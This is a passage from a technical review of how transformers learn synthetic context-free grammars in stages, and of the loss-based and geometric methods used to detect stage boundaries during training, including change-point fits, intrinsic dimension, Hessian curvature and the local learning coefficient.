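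The random hierarchy model with s = 2 partly resembles the dense grammar. If m grows in proportion to v, the model's first two steps need data proportional to v² and v⁴. The ratio between them grows as v², as in the dense grammar, but both powers are one higher. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since the two results measure different things and come from different grammars.

The number of layers a network needs also seems to depend on sparsity. At β = 2, networks with one attention layer matched two-layer networks at first but stopped improving before they reached the best loss. At β = 6, one layer was enough. Learning a sparse grammar may therefore not require a separate circuit for the latent symbols, in which case the second stage could not be dated by when such a circuit forms.

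### Percolation and narrow tasks

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, used a larger artificial language to study when a network becomes able to use what it has learned for other tasks, which the loss on a single prediction task doesn't show. A context-free grammar produces a sequence of parts of speech, and a second set of rules, the *type constraints*, limits which words can fill that sequence. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten separate classes, and each entity has a random 15% of the properties in its class.

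They trained a transformer on fresh sentences at every step. In 80% of the examples it had to produce any valid sentence, in 10% it had to unscramble a shuffled one, and in 10% it had to build a sentence from given words. It learned in this order:

1. After about 100 steps, it produced grammatical sentences, but it was still poor at the two narrower tasks.
2. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that fit their subjects and objects. Shortly afterwards, it suddenly improved at both narrower tasks.
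3. Later, it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities, and its accuracy slowly rose from about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, to 30–35%. Memorising the pairs in the training data would have allowed 20% at best, so it must have inferred some of the others.

Lubana and colleagues compare the third phase to *percolation*, the sudden appearance of one large connected cluster as a network of points gains random links. Here the points are entities and properties, and each pair that occurs together in the training data adds a link. If "man" occurs with both "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" occurs with "walk", then "lawyer" is indirectly linked to "stoic", and the transformer could infer that a lawyer can be stoic.

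For E entities and K properties, a large cluster appears once there are about √(EK) links between them. In a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. If the number of pairs seen grows in proportion to training time, the third phase should begin at a step proportional to √K, so four times as many properties would double the number of steps before it begins.

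When the researchers varied the number of descriptive properties, the start of the third phase moved as predicted, while the steps at which the transformer learned the grammar and the verbs didn't change. This is better evidence than the order of the phases alone, which would look much the same if the skills were independent and differed only in difficulty. However, the percolation model doesn't fully account for how the number of properties, K, affects when the transformer begins to unscramble descriptive sentences. That step grew as K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties made it eight times as late. Lubana and colleagues suspect that the transformer also needs time to learn the unscrambling itself, but they don't explain the exponent.

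### Moving a boundary or merging two

An experimenter can use these results to test a detector. If the detector responds to learning, changing a parameter should move its boundaries by roughly the predicted factor. In the random hierarchy model with v = 32, raising m from 8 to 11 should multiply the data needed for the three steps by about 1.6, 3.0 and 5.6. In the Random Language Model, raising β from 1.2 to 6 should reduce the number of boundaries from two to one. The number of descriptive properties in Lubana and colleagues' language is especially useful because changing it moves only the later boundaries, so the earlier ones serve as a control within the same run.

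Changing a parameter often changes more than when a rule is learned. With m = 11, the first fall in loss shrinks from about 1.3 to 1.0 nats, so a detector that responds to large falls might miss it. Adding a boundary by increasing the depth, L, should leave P_ℓ unchanged, because L doesn't appear in its formula. But in Cagnetta and Wyart's convolutional networks, the data needed for the first step grew in proportion to the length of the context, which their formula doesn't predict. A network also learns rules in order of depth only within one hierarchy, since it may learn separate subgrammars in parallel. It is therefore best to check the predicted factors against the reference losses in each new set-up before using them to judge a detector.

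## Grammars with varying parse trees and the growth of parsing circuits

English sentences have parse trees of different shapes, unlike sentences in the random hierarchy model, so readers have to work out which words belong together. "The complex houses" can be a noun phrase about complicated buildings, but in "The complex houses forty families" it is a subject followed by a verb. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* gives this example and extends the random hierarchy model to trees of varying shape. An ambiguity is *local* if the rest of the sentence settles it, as "forty families" does here, and *global* if the complete sentence still has more than one parse tree.

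### Two passes over a small sentence

The inside–outside algorithm handles both kinds of ambiguity. A small grammar is enough to follow it step by step:

- S → A B (probability 1/2), A C (1/4), or C A (1/4)
- A → x y, or x y z
- B → y z, or z x x
- C → x z, or y y x

The rules for A, B and C have probability 1/2 each. Suppose a sentence has five tokens, the first four are x y z x, and a network has to predict the last one. Two trees fit:

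```
S                 S
├── A             ├── A
│   ├── x         │   ├── x
│   └── y         │   ├── y
└── B             │   └── z
    ├── z         └── C
    ├── x             ├── x
    └── x             └── z
```

The *inside pass* works upwards from the tokens. For every run of neighbouring tokens and every latent symbol, it calculates the probability that the symbol produces exactly those tokens. If M(i…j, z) is this probability for symbol z and tokens i to j, then for rules with two children

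M(i…j, z) = Σ P(z → a b) M(i…k, a) M(k+1…j, b)

where the sum runs over all rules for z and all split points k. Rules with three children add a similar term with two split points. Among the four known tokens, the pass finds A over x y, A over x y z, and B over y z, each with probability 1/2. The B is spurious. It would leave the first x by itself, and no rule produces a single token.

The *outside pass* works down from S. For a symbol in a given place, it calculates the probability of producing that symbol there along with all the known tokens around it. A child's value is its parent's value multiplied by the probability of the rule and by the inside values of the other children.

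1. B over the last three tokens needs S → A B and an A over x y, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. C over the last two tokens needs S → A C and an A over x y z, which gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.
3. A over the last two tokens needs S → C A and a C over x y z. No such rule for C exists, so the value is 0.
4. For the last token, x gets 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 from B → z x x, z gets 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16 from C → x z, and y gets 0.

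Dividing by the total gives x a probability of 2/3 and z a probability of 1/3. A trigram predictor, which uses only the preceding z x, also gives x 2/3, but it gives y and z 1/6 each. Locally, x y could be an A, and only the rest of the sentence rules it out.

Listing the trees would have been easier here, but their number grows very quickly. Three levels of rules with two or three children per symbol already give 1,872 tree shapes. The two passes avoid listing them by calculating each value once and reusing it in every tree that contains it.

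### A grammar with calculable stages

Parley trained transformers on a grammar of this size, with three levels of rules and v = 8 symbols at each level. Every latent symbol has two rules that produce two children and 16 that produce three, and it uses each kind half the time. Sentences therefore have between 8 and 27 tokens. The rules are random and use a fraction f = 1/4 of all possible pairs and triples, so an arbitrary pair of tokens has a one in four chance of matching a rule. Complete sentences almost never have more than one tree shape when f is at most about 3/8, so nearly all the ambiguity in this grammar is local.

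The networks had six or twelve layers and trained on fresh sentences in batches of 128. Their only task was to predict the last token of each sentence. Parley tested them on sentences in which every rule has three children, the hardest shape to learn. Such a sentence needs 13 three-child choices in a row, which happens in one training sentence out of 8,192. By the last checkpoint Parley probed, a network had trained on about 268 million sentences, and only about 33,000 of them would have had this shape. The grammar can produce more than 10¹⁶ such sentences, so memorising them wouldn't help.

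The first two reference losses depend on how a predictor treats the final three tokens, a b c. They can come from one rule with three children. Alternatively, b c can come from a rule with two children, with a belonging to the symbol before. Given a and b, an average of vf = 2 values of c fit each possibility. A predictor that knows that all the test sentences are ternary has two candidates, and a loss of ln(vf) = 0.69 nats. Parley calls this the fixed-tree trigram loss. A predictor without that knowledge has about four candidates, which would cost ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Some tokens fit both possibilities and are therefore more likely than others, which lowers the loss by f ln 2 = 0.17. The result is

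ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 0.69 + 0.52 = 1.21 nats

Both formulas assume that vf is large, but here it is only 2. Parley checked the second formula against sampled grammars and found it accurate at these settings, but the approximation looks rough. If the number of candidates, which varies between contexts, follows a binomial distribution, Parley's unsimplified formulas give about 0.9 and 1.3 nats. The order of the two levels is reliable, but matching the height of a plateau still requires calculating the loss for the actual grammar.

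Each further level of rules lets more of the sentence rule out candidates. If N_ℓ is the average number of candidates left when a predictor knows the lowest ℓ levels, then for fixed ternary trees

N_ℓ = 1 + (v − 1)(m₃ N_ℓ₋₁ − 1) / (v³ − 1)

where m₃ = 16 is the number of ternary rules per symbol. Starting from N₁ = 2, this gives 1.42 and 1.30 candidates, or losses of about 0.35 and 0.26 nats. With varying trees the values are practically the same, since a predictor that knows the rules can work out the tree shape. Parley confirmed the first of them with a restricted inside–outside algorithm, which uses the real rules for the two lowest levels and treats all combinations at the top level as equally likely.

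### Four stages and three latent symbols

The test loss went through four stages. Parley chose a checkpoint for each stage and trained probes to read three latent symbols from the network's internal vectors. A 27-token test sentence divides into nine groups of three tokens, each with one latent symbol above it, and also into three larger groups of nine tokens.

| Stage | Checkpoint (step) | What the network uses | Reference loss (nats) | Newly readable symbol |
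|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | Final trigram, binary or ternary | 1.21 | None |
| 1b | 16,384 | Final trigram, ternary only | 0.69 | Over tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | Two lowest levels of rules | 0.35 | Over tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | All three levels | 0.26 | Over tokens 1–9 |

The step from 1a to 1b, which doesn't exist for fixed trees, depends on the group just before the final one. If the last six tokens form two valid triples in a row, the final triple almost certainly comes from a single rule, because such a pattern arises by chance only with a probability of order f³. Once the network has identified the symbol over tokens 22–24, it no longer has to split its prediction between the two readings. To lower the loss further, it also needs the symbol over tokens 19–21, which completes the group of nine that contains the last token.

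The last drop in loss is by far the smallest, at about 0.09 nats. It occurs somewhere between training steps 262,144 and 2,097,152.

Parley first used the grammar to derive which symbol each stage requires and then found that symbol with the probes, which makes the match more convincing than a general rise in probe accuracy would be. However, all the experiments used one grammar. Parley argues that the losses hardly vary between random grammars with the same settings, but similar losses don't establish that the symbols would become readable in the same order. Parley also probed only one checkpoint per stage, so the results can't show exactly when each symbol became readable.

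Parley also doesn't report a causal test. One could replace the vector at token 9 with the vector from a sentence that has a different symbol there, and check whether the prediction changes as the grammar requires. Researchers ran this kind of swap on networks that had memorised a set of Markov chains.

The calculations give the height of each plateau but not when it occurs. Parley leaves open how much data each stage needs, so the varying-tree grammar does not yet have a formula like the one for fixed trees, where each additional level multiplies the required data by a known factor.

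### How the layers divide the work

To see where in the network the prediction forms, Parley trained a second set of probes to predict the last token from the vector at the final position after each layer. This amounts to cutting off the later layers and fitting a new output layer. In stages 1a and 1b, the first few layers were enough to reach the network's full performance. In stages 2 and 3, the prediction kept improving through the second half of the network, and stage 3 needed more of those layers than stage 2.

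The probes for the latent symbols reached their best accuracy by the middle layer. Parley therefore interprets the first half of the network as the inside pass, which builds up latent symbols, and the second half as the outside pass, which uses them to narrow down the last token. The pattern was the same in networks with six and twelve layers.

Networks trained only on ternary sentences were organised differently. With three layers, one for each level of rules, the stage 1 loss was already available after the first layer, the stage 2 loss after the second, and the stage 3 loss after the third. The division into halves therefore seems to be a response to varying trees rather than a general property of transformers. Three-layer networks failed to reach the final loss on varying trees, even with wider vectors, about ten million steps and a search over training settings. Parley conjectures that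 three levels of rules need at least four layers. Six layers worked better, and twelve brought almost no further benefit.

The evidence is stronger for the inside half than for the outside half, because the probes identify particular latent symbols in the inside half but only measure prediction quality in the outside half. Any method that gradually combined the latent symbols into a prediction would give a similar curve, whether or not it calculated outside probabilities.

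### Parsing in finished models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for signs of a parsing algorithm in fully trained networks. Their grammars have seven levels, including the root and the tokens, and most have only three symbols per level, which makes them highly ambiguous. The sentences are typically 200 to 350 tokens long. The networks were the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and were trained for 100,000 steps to predict every next token.

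Allen-Zhu and Li first tested whether the latent symbols above each token could be read from the last layer. They used a probe that could combine information from all positions. On their hardest grammar, in a trained network with rotary position embeddings, it identified 93% to 100% of the symbols, depending on the level. The same kind of probe identified 45% to 71% in a network with random weights. Each level has so few symbols that even random features are quite informative, so the raw accuracies overstate what the trained network has learned.

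They then restricted the probe to a token at the end of a subtree and its immediate neighbours, and it still worked well. A symbol's identity is therefore stored where its group of tokens ends, and Parley used this finding to decide where to place the probes. Allen-Zhu and Li also subtracted the average attention for each distance, since heads attend more at some distances whatever the tokens are. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring subtrees. The inside pass needs this connection because, to combine tokens 1–9 and 10–18 into one larger group, the network has to bring information from position 9 to position 18.

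The researchers conclude that the networks largely mimic this kind of calculation, though they can't say which version, because the steps can be arranged in exponentially many ways. One of their comparisons weakens the argument from attention. They trained a network whose heads always averaged over fixed windows of past tokens, so its attention could not respond to subtree boundaries. On the hardest grammar, its predictions were closer to the true probabilities than those of the standard GPT-2 design (a KL divergence of 0.0011 versus 0.0046), though networks with rotary or relative position embeddings did better still. Its latent symbols were as readable as the rotary network's. Attention between subtree ends may therefore help, but a network can learn most of the grammar without it.

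Allen-Zhu and Li also report that information about the latent symbols appears gradually and level by level during training. They ran each training configuration only once and did not compare the loss with a series of reference predictors, so their work tells us much more about the finished circuit than about when it forms.

### Learning the rules from neighbouring tokens

With varying trees, a network can't simply group the first three tokens and compare their correlations with the rest, as it could with a fixed tree. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* shows that correlations between neighbouring tokens are enough anyway. Its task is to identify the top symbol of a sentence, and it sets out an algorithm that learns the rules from examples:

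1. For each pair of tokens, measure how its occurrence anywhere in a sentence correlates with the top symbol. If the vocabulary is large, pairs that come from one rule have much stronger correlations than pairs that are neighbours by accident.
2. Group the strongly correlated pairs by the pattern of their correlations. Pairs with the same pattern have the same parent symbol.
3. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the correlations that come merely from a pair inside the triple.
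4. Use the rules found so far to mark every place where a latent symbol could be. Some of these are spurious, but their effect on the correlations is negligible for large vocabularies. Repeat the procedure one level up.

For L levels, the number of examples required is roughly proportional to

(p₂²/2)^(1−L) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

where p₂ is the probability of using a binary rule, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of binary and ternary rules per symbol. The larger number, m₃, appears only once. The strongest clues about a ternary rule at the bottom come from sentences in which all the rules above it are binary, so the easy trees help with learning the hard rules.

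With three levels and f fixed at 1/4, the predicted amount of data grows as v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary requires 32 times as much data. When the researchers rescaled the learning curves of convolutional networks by v⁵, the curves lined up. They tested transformers on grammars with fewer rules, where the formula predicts growth as v², and the results were consistent with that.

The formula gives one threshold for the whole task rather than a separate one for each step. The researchers derived it from an algorithm they constructed, and they only conjecture that deep networks learn in a similar way. For next-token prediction, they expect latent symbols higher in the tree to become learnable as data grows. This agrees with Parley's later experiments, but they don't predict how much more data each level should need.

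### Subgrammars learned side by side

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) report the opposite of staged learning. They divide a grammar into *subgrammars*. In the simplest case, a subgrammar is a latent symbol with all the rules needed to expand it. For example, in a grammar that begins with S → NP VP, the noun phrase and the verb phrase each have their own subgrammar.

The log-probability that a language model assigns to a sentence is a sum with one term per token. Schulz and colleagues group these terms by the subgrammar that produced each token. They prove that the KL divergence between the grammar and the model is the sum of contributions from the grammar's subgrammars, and that each contribution splits again in the same way. When they trained small transformers on several grammars, all the contributions fell together, so the networks did not learn the simpler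 parts before the whole.

The sum holds at every point in training, whatever the order of learning. The researchers add a condition to explain the parallel curves. If a training step that improves one subgrammar never makes another worse, gradient descent learns all of them in parallel. They believe their networks meet this condition but haven't tested it. Even if the networks do, "parallel" is a weak conclusion, because the condition doesn't require the subgrammars to be learned at similar speeds. One could reach its best loss after 1,000 steps and another after 100,000 without either getting worse.

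Schulz and colleagues compare their result with the stages that Cagnetta and Wyart found on fixed trees, and point to two differences. The fixed-tree grammars have no recursion, which limits the length of their sentences, and the networks trained on them predict only the final token. Schulz and colleagues leave a common theory to future work. Their grammars are also unambiguous, so a network trained on them has no equivalent of stage 1a.

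The two findings probably conflict less than they appear to, because the two approaches divide the loss differently. Suppose each sentence has two halves, each generated by its own dense, layered grammar. A network could learn the lowest rules of both grammars at about the same time and the higher rules of both much later. The two subgrammars' contributions to the loss would then fall together, as Schulz and colleagues observe, and each would fall in steps, as Cagnetta and Wyart observe.

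An average over sentences can also hide something the network learns late or not at all. Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on nested parentheses until its average loss was very low. They then tested it on increasingly long sentence beginnings that all had the same correct next-token probabilities. The error stayed low when the extra length came from short, completed brackets, but grew when it came from brackets inside brackets. Deeply nested sentences are so rare in the training data that these errors barely affect the KL divergence.

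### Hierarchical rules learned late

In other experiments, the step does not appear in the usual measure because the crude rule and the correct one fit the training data equally well. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used such data in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. One task was to turn English statements into questions, which a network could do by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the right question for "The dog will chase the cat that has barked". Only the second works for "The dog that has barked will chase the cat", because the first would produce a question that begins with "Has". The training set contains only sentences on which the two rules agree, and the test set contains those on which they differ.

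The other two tasks were to change the tense of a sentence and to close nested brackets in patterns absent from the training data. For each task, the researchers trained networks with two to ten layers for 300,000 or 400,000 steps, using ten random seeds per depth. At the best depth, accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off early, while accuracy on new kinds kept rising long afterwards. On the two English tasks, average accuracy on the new kinds was below 50% at the point where earlier studies had stopped training, and around 80% by the end. The researchers call this *structural grokking*, after the "grokking" that others had observed in small arithmetic tasks, where test performance improves long after training performance has plateaued.

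The evidence for when this change happens is weaker than the evidence that it happens. Murty and colleagues used accuracy to decide when performance on familiar sentences had settled, but the loss may still have been falling then. They also averaged the curves over ten seeds, which would hide sudden jumps in individual runs.

The change also depended on the network's depth. Most seeds learned the hierarchical rule at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks learned it rarely or never. To look for a cause, Murty and colleagues measured how closely a network's internal computation resembles that of a tree-shaped network. This score rose during training at every depth and was highest at the depth that generalised best. The trees that best fitted the computation also moved closer to the correct parse trees in all the networks, including those that never generalised. A network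 can therefore contain roughly the right parse and still apply the wrong rule, which is a good reason to test Parley's latent symbols causally.

### What decides whether steps appear

Only one of these comparisons changes a single feature of the grammar and keeps the task the same. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta varied how many rules matter, and their networks learned dense grammars in two steps and sparse ones in a single step. This is the best evidence that the grammar itself can determine whether a network learns in separate steps. Separate steps appear only when the levels of structure take very different amounts of training, and in sparse grammars the amounts are too similar.

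Recursion could have a similar effect. In a layered grammar, each level has its own symbols and rules, so a network that has learned one level must still learn the rules of the next. A recursive grammar uses the same rules at every depth, so what a network learns from shallow sentences also applies to deeper ones. This may be why Schulz and colleagues see no steps, although the failure on deeply nested parentheses suggests the transfer is incomplete.

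Predicting only the last token is a less convincing explanation. It makes steps easier to see, though, because the best loss at that position depends on every level of the tree, whereas an average over all positions mixes easy predictions with hard ones. But transformers trained on Markov chains learn in clear stages even when they predict every token, and steps also occur in networks that don't predict the next token. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained encoder-only transformers, which can read a sentence in both directions, to identify the root of a fixed tree or to fill in masked tokens. They controlled how far up the tree the correlations in the data reached, and found that the networks learned longer-range correlations one level at a time.

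The training task affects how much of the tree a network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network trained to fill in masked tokens was much worse at the symbols near the root. On the hardest grammar, its accuracy at the highest level they probed was 78%, compared with 94% for the rotary network. They suggest that the masked-token network can usually guess a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it. If learning the upper levels hardly lowers the loss, there may be no late step in learning.

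Even the order of the stages depends on what researchers measure. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) followed a transformer through 150,000 training steps on a synthetic grammar and found that it learned "global" categories by step 24,000, intermediate ones by 69,000 and "local" ones by 134,000. The study measured how the embeddings of individual tokens cluster into broad and narrow classes. A broad class pools evidence from many tokens, so a network plausibly learns it early. Parley's levels, where local information comes first, describe how much of a sentence one symbol covers. Larger groups have weaker correlations with the token to be predicted. A network could therefore learn broad word classes before narrow ones and short phrases before long ones in the same run.

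Researchers could test this directly by training networks on Parley's grammar to predict every token and recording the loss separately for each position and subtree. If the steps at the last position still appeared, the choice of task could not explain why Schulz and colleagues found none. Researchers could then let the three levels share one set of rules, which would make the grammar closer to a recursive one without changing the sentence lengths.

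## What loss-based and geometric detectors compute

Detectors use only what any training run provides, such as the loss curve, checkpoints or text the network generates, so they don't need reference losses. Some detectors track the network's loss or other outputs. Geometric detectors use the shape of the loss landscape around the current weights, or the arrangement of the vectors inside the network.

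### Slopes and plateaus of the loss

The simplest detector calculates the slope of the loss at each checkpoint. It treats a slope close to zero as a plateau and marks a boundary where the loss starts to fall again.

Whether a detector reports a plateau depends on the time axis. If L′ is the slope per training step t, then the slope with respect to ln t is t·L′. An exact zero in one is also a zero in the other, but real loss curves rarely stop falling completely, so the detector needs a threshold. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 nats with every tenfold increase in steps. In logarithmic time the slope is constant and there is no plateau. In linear time the slope at step 100,000 is a hundredth of the slope at step 1,000, so it eventually falls below any fixed threshold and the detector reports a plateau. Logarithmic time can also create a false plateau. If the loss falls steadily by 0.01 nats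 every 1,000 steps, it barely changes over the first 1,000, but those steps fill three quarters of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000, so the steady fall looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

Averaging also hides rare skills. If a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 1,000, the average loss falls by 0.002 nats. Testing every checkpoint on the same sequences removes much of the random variation, but gradual improvement on the other tokens can easily lower the average by more than 0.002 nats.

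### Change points and hidden states

A change-point fit divides the curve into segments, fits a constant or a straight line to each, and places the breakpoints where they minimise the squared error. It penalises each additional breakpoint, because otherwise adding more would always reduce the error.

For example, a network trained on the two-state chain with reference losses of 0.500 and 0.395 might stay near the first level for ten checkpoints and the second for ten, with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 nats. Fitting one constant instead of two levels adds a squared error of about 138 times the noise variance. A common penalty for an extra level and breakpoint is 2 ln 20, or about 6 times the noise variance, so the fit includes the boundary. It would miss a step smaller than about 0.022 nats, because adding the boundary would reduce the error by less than the penalty.

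The method can also report false boundaries. If the loss falls in a straight line by 0.4 nats over the same twenty checkpoints, a fit with constant segments will report about five. Fitting straight lines instead avoids this, but can produce false boundaries when the loss curve bends smoothly. Aoyama and colleagues estimate when induction heads form using a three-line change-point fit, which always returns two breakpoints, however gradual the change.

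A hidden Markov model can combine several statistics, with the Markov chain describing the training run instead of the training data. In this model, the run is in one of K hidden states at each checkpoint and moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state has its own typical range of statistics. An algorithm estimates these probabilities and ranges from the recorded runs, then finds the most likely sequence of states. A boundary is a checkpoint where the state changes. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to statistics such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights, recorded over many runs with different random seeds. They found that some runs passed through "detour" states that slowed learning.

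Researchers have to choose K and the statistics. If the norm of the weights grows throughout training, the model may divide this growth into small, medium and large, and report boundaries unrelated to what the network has learned. The fixed probabilities also favour certain stage lengths. A state with a 95% chance of continuing lasts 20 checkpoints on average, and how much training that covers depends on how often the researchers saved the network.

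### Late and early positions

Another detector uses Olsson and colleagues' comparison of the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. Hoogland and colleagues subtract the loss at the earlier token from the loss at the later one, so a more negative score means the network benefits more from its context. The detector places a boundary where the score starts to drop.

This score can't identify which method the network uses. On random two-state Markov chains, the loss is near 0.69 nats early in a sequence, and later approaches 0.56 with the unigram strategy and 0.48 with the bigram strategy. Counting tokens alone therefore produces over 60% of the final gap between early and late loss, and the largest change in the score could come well before the induction head forms. If all sequences come from one fixed chain, a network can learn the transitions perfectly without producing any gap.

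### Counting words in generated text

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and generated 30,000 tokens from it at each checkpoint. They split the output into words and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

Next, they divided the words into windows of 21 and counted the correct and incorrect ones in each. If rare events happen independently, their counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The *index of dispersion*

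D = variance / mean

is therefore 1 for such events, below 1 for counts that are more even, and above 1 for counts that come in bursts. The researchers also calculated the KL divergence between the observed counts and a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

In five runs with different seeds, correct words began near D = 1 and ended below it, while incorrect words moved the other way. Hong and Hong place the transition at epochs 230 to 250, when both measures changed abruptly but the training and validation losses stayed smooth. Around the same time, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

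The change in D is weaker evidence than it seems, because gradual improvement can also produce it. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window follows a binomial distribution with mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). D is therefore 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As the network makes fewer mistakes and p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones.

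This calculation doesn't explain why correct words briefly returned to D ≈ 1 during the transition. A temporary drop in the share of correct words could explain it, and plotting that share would be an easy check. The date is also imprecise. Hong and Hong use "epoch" and "step" interchangeably, and they say a checkpoint at 350 matches changes they elsewhere place at 230 to 250. They also describe their sampling as greedy, which means it always picks the most likely character, so a small change in probabilities can abruptly change the output, just as it can abruptly change accuracy.

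The method needs a division into valid and invalid words. A grammar provides one for its sentences, but a Markov chain where every transition is possible has no invalid outputs.

### Distances between internal vectors

Geometric detectors don't need generated text. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) combines several of them with linear probes. One of these detectors measures the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which a network's vectors vary locally. For example, vectors with 1,000 entries have an intrinsic dimension of two if they are spread over a curved two-dimensional surface.

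To estimate this dimension, the researchers measure the distances r₁ and r₂ from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r grows as r^d, so there is more room for a second neighbour that is only slightly further away than the first. If the vectors are evenly spread locally, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, which gives

ID = 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁)

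An average of 0.5 means two dimensions, and an average of 0.1 means ten. Aljaafari and colleagues average the result over all layers. They expect it to start low, rise during a transition, and then level off or fall, so a boundary would appear as a bend in this curve.

Averaging over layers can hide changes that cancel, such as one layer going from 10 to 14 dimensions while another goes from 14 to 10. The estimate can also fail when the synthetic vocabulary is small. In a two-state chain, two 0s at the same position have identical embeddings, so r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The estimate works only in layers where the vectors have become different enough.

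### The path of training

Researchers can also treat each checkpoint as one long vector of either the network's weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these vectors vary most. Plotting the first two or three components shows the path of training, and a sharp turn may mark a boundary between stages.

Turns also appear in paths without any stages. For a random walk in many dimensions, the first principal component explains about 61% of the variance and follows half a cosine wave over the run. The second follows a full wave. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the run, so the turn would come twice as late in a run twice as long.

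Hoogland and colleagues made this comparison for the vectors that encode position in their language model. Principal component analysis of these vectors within single checkpoints gave curves like those of a random walk, but at step 6,400 the first component contained 94.2% of the variance, well above the 61% expected for a random walk. They inferred that the vectors lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, which would help attention heads attend to several recent tokens. A similar comparison is a sensible minimum test before calling a turn in the training path a boundary.

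### Curvature

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues λᵢ give the curvature in perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. The *effective rank* measures how many directions share the curvature:

r_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = |λᵢ| / Σ|λⱼ|

Aljaafari and colleagues combine the two in a curvature score,

C(H) = Tr(H) / √r_eff

If four directions each have curvature 4, the trace is 16, the effective rank is 4 and the score is 8. If the curvatures are instead 13, 1, 1 and 1, the trace is still 16, but the effective rank falls to about 2 and the score rises to 11.3. The score is therefore high when the landscape is steeply curved, especially if the curvature is concentrated in a few directions. The researchers expect curvature to spike briefly at a transition and then decline.

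A large network has far too many weights to compute the full Hessian, so Aljaafari and colleagues estimate only its largest eigenvalues. Some eigenvalues can also be negative during training. With curvatures of 5 and −5, the trace and the score are both zero, even though the landscape is far from flat. Aljaafari and colleagues also interpret these numbers inconsistently. They associate a low effective rank with abstraction and a high C(H) with memorisation or reorganisation, but a low effective rank raises C(H).

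The curvature of the loss can change even when the network's predictions don't. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the loss is (uv − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same product, but the trace of the Hessian is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. A shift from one to the other would look like a large change to a geometric detector, though the model would have learned nothing.

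### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how the set of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is the *multiplicity*, which is 1 in the simplest cases.

With a single weight w, the volume is the length of an interval. For the loss w², the interval runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length is 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. For w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, and the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The loss w⁴ is more *degenerate* because the weight can move further from zero before the loss exceeds a small ε.

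The Hessian does not capture this difference, because the second derivative of w⁴ at zero is 0, the same as for a weight that has no effect. The LLC is 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the unused weight. Conversely, w² and 100w² have very different curvatures but the same LLC. In a network with d weights and an ordinary quadratic minimum, the LLC is d/2, so one can think of it as a count of effective parameters. It is also the number of extra bits of precision the weights need to halve the remaining excess loss.

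### Estimating the LLC

No one can calculate these volumes directly for a transformer. Hoogland and colleagues instead use an estimator from earlier work by Lau and colleagues, which shakes the weights and measures how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ [average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*)]

Here w* stands for the checkpoint's weights and ℓ for the loss. The average is over random weights w with a probability proportional to

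exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The factor nβ sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples, and γ keeps them close to the checkpoint. With γ = 0, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, so the estimator returns exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

The sampling procedure, *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics*, resembles training with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint's weights.
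2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data and change the weights by (η/2)[−nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w* − w)], where η is the step size. Then add random noise with variance η.
3. Repeat this many times in several independent chains, average the losses, subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by nβ.

For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps with batches of 100 sequences, and set nβ to 100/ln 100, or about 22. All checkpoints together took around 200 GPU hours. They used the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother.

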